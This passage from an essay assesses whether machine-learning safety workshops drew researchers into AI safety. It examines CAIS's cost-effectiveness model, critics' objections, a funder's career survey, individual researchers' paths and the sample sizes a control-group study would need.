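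The modellers acknowledged this weakness, writing that asking practitioners was "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". They said future assessments should compare participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group. They also calculated that two plausible views about which research matters could produce results that differ more than a thousandfold.

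Readers objected to the same step. One LessWrong commenter asked where the number of "conversions" came from. The modellers replied that they had asked practitioners, and that the number hardly affected the ranking of the programmes. They wrote that the assumed effects on research direction differed between programmes by a factor of only about two, while the cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20.

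The commenter was not satisfied, because the practitioners' similar guesses did not rule out a large difference between workshops and social events. If one converted a hundred times as many people as the other, the ranking would have to change. The commenter accepted that CAIS might want a tool for turning its intuitions into decisions, but thought it would be of little use to anyone who did not know why the practitioners held those intuitions. This seems right, because the model shows what follows from believing that the workshop redirected a few researchers but gives an outsider little reason to believe it.

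A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum examined the code for the social event. It implied that attending raised the relevance of a person's research from 0.206 to 0.257, or about 25 per cent. The commenter found this surprising for a single event. The code also seemed to divide a total by 400 attendees when other settings implied about 312. The commenter was not sure they had understood it correctly, and the discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty about the event's effect.

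The discount rate is more a matter of opinion. The modellers argued that new fields grow exponentially, so if mechanistic interpretability had started a year earlier, it might have had 20 per cent more researchers by 2023. They acknowledged that others expect the most useful safety work to require more advanced models, in which case future research should count for more. A different rate would change the workshop's total a great deal but not its rank among programmes for working researchers, because these programmes all aim to influence research immediately.

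### How people say they entered the field

Asya, who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, has published a survey of the people such programmes are supposed to produce. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, sponsored the 2016 workshop in Barcelona. In 2023 her team asked people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or were likely to, which four influences had mattered most to their careers, without suggesting answers.

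Of 329 respondents, 25 per cent named a university group, 20 per cent named the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and 12 per cent named effective altruism conferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI risk and other subjects came next, with 11 per cent. The published list of common answers includes items that only five people named, but no workshop at a machine learning conference.

The result suggests that conference workshops were not a main route into the field, but it doesn't refute CAIS's estimate. The respondents included employees of AI companies and safety organisations, and promising people early in their careers. A professor who heard a talk and moved a tenth of their lab's work to robustness might never have received the survey, yet professors carry the most weight per person in CAIS's model. The survey also took place within about a year of the ML Safety workshop. If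 the workshop had redirected only four people, a survey of 329 could easily have missed them all.

Asya also asked several people who she thought were doing high-impact work how they had come to do it. Some credited "workshops", but they meant retreats and residential courses, not conference workshops. At a retreat, one man met a researcher who offered him a teaching post at a machine learning bootcamp, which led to an internship and then a job. Asya speculates that meeting others at a similar stage, especially in person, makes people take changing careers more seriously. The ML Safety workshop, which took place online, offered much less opportunity for such meetings.

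One of the people she asked, Marius Hobbhahn, had co-authored two posters at the ML Safety workshop, including the survey of moral attitudes. He later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. According to the summary of his story, somebody gave him a book on superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015, and he chose his later studies to prepare for work on AI safety. He began safety research with a grant in 2022 and paused his doctorate in early 2023 to join MATS. The summary does not mention the workshop. He was already committed to safety, and the workshop gave him somewhere to present his results.

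These stories are not a random sample, because Asya chose them for an essay that encourages people to work on university groups and training programmes, which her team funds. Someone looking for researchers influenced by a conference might have collected a very different set.

### Submissions and later work

Safety workshops have attracted more papers since 2016, when the Barcelona workshop had 29. The ML Safety workshop had 133 in 2022, and SoLaR had 71 in 2024. But machine learning conferences grew quickly over the same period, so some increase was likely even if safety had become no more popular. The 2022 prizes, worth about $750 per poster, presumably attracted some entries. Some authors had submitted their papers to ICLR or AAAI before the workshop's deadline, so the workshop cannot have prompted that research.

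The mix of subjects is also inconclusive. Long-term safety made up 14 per cent of SafeML's papers, and alignment made up 20 per cent of the sample from the ML Safety workshop. The two categories do not match exactly, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Individual careers can at least show the order of events. In September 2022, Javier Rando announced work on gender bias. In October, he and his colleagues released their paper on the Stable Diffusion filter. By November 2023, he was helping run two competitions for the SaTML conference, one on finding Trojans in language models and the other on stopping a model from revealing a secret. This is the kind of change CAIS hoped for, but it began before the workshop met, and Florian Tramèr, his co-author and later supervisor, may have influenced him more than any prize.

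Comparing researchers before and after the workshop would not isolate its effect either, because ChatGPT came out shortly before the workshop. In the following months, many people who had never attended a safety workshop became interested in language models and their risks. A researcher who moved from image classification to jailbreaking in 2023 might have done so without the workshop.

The control group that CAIS's modellers recommended would deal with this problem. For example, a study could compare the later papers of the workshop's authors with those of researchers who had submitted similar work to ICLR that autumn but not to the workshop. But the effect that CAIS assumed is probably too small for such a study to detect. Suppose 5 per cent of these researchers would have moved into safety anyway, and the workshop raised the share to 6 per cent. A study would need about 8,000 people in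 each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, but the workshop had only about 570 participants. With so few participants, a study could detect only a much larger effect, such as a rise from 5 to 10 per cent.
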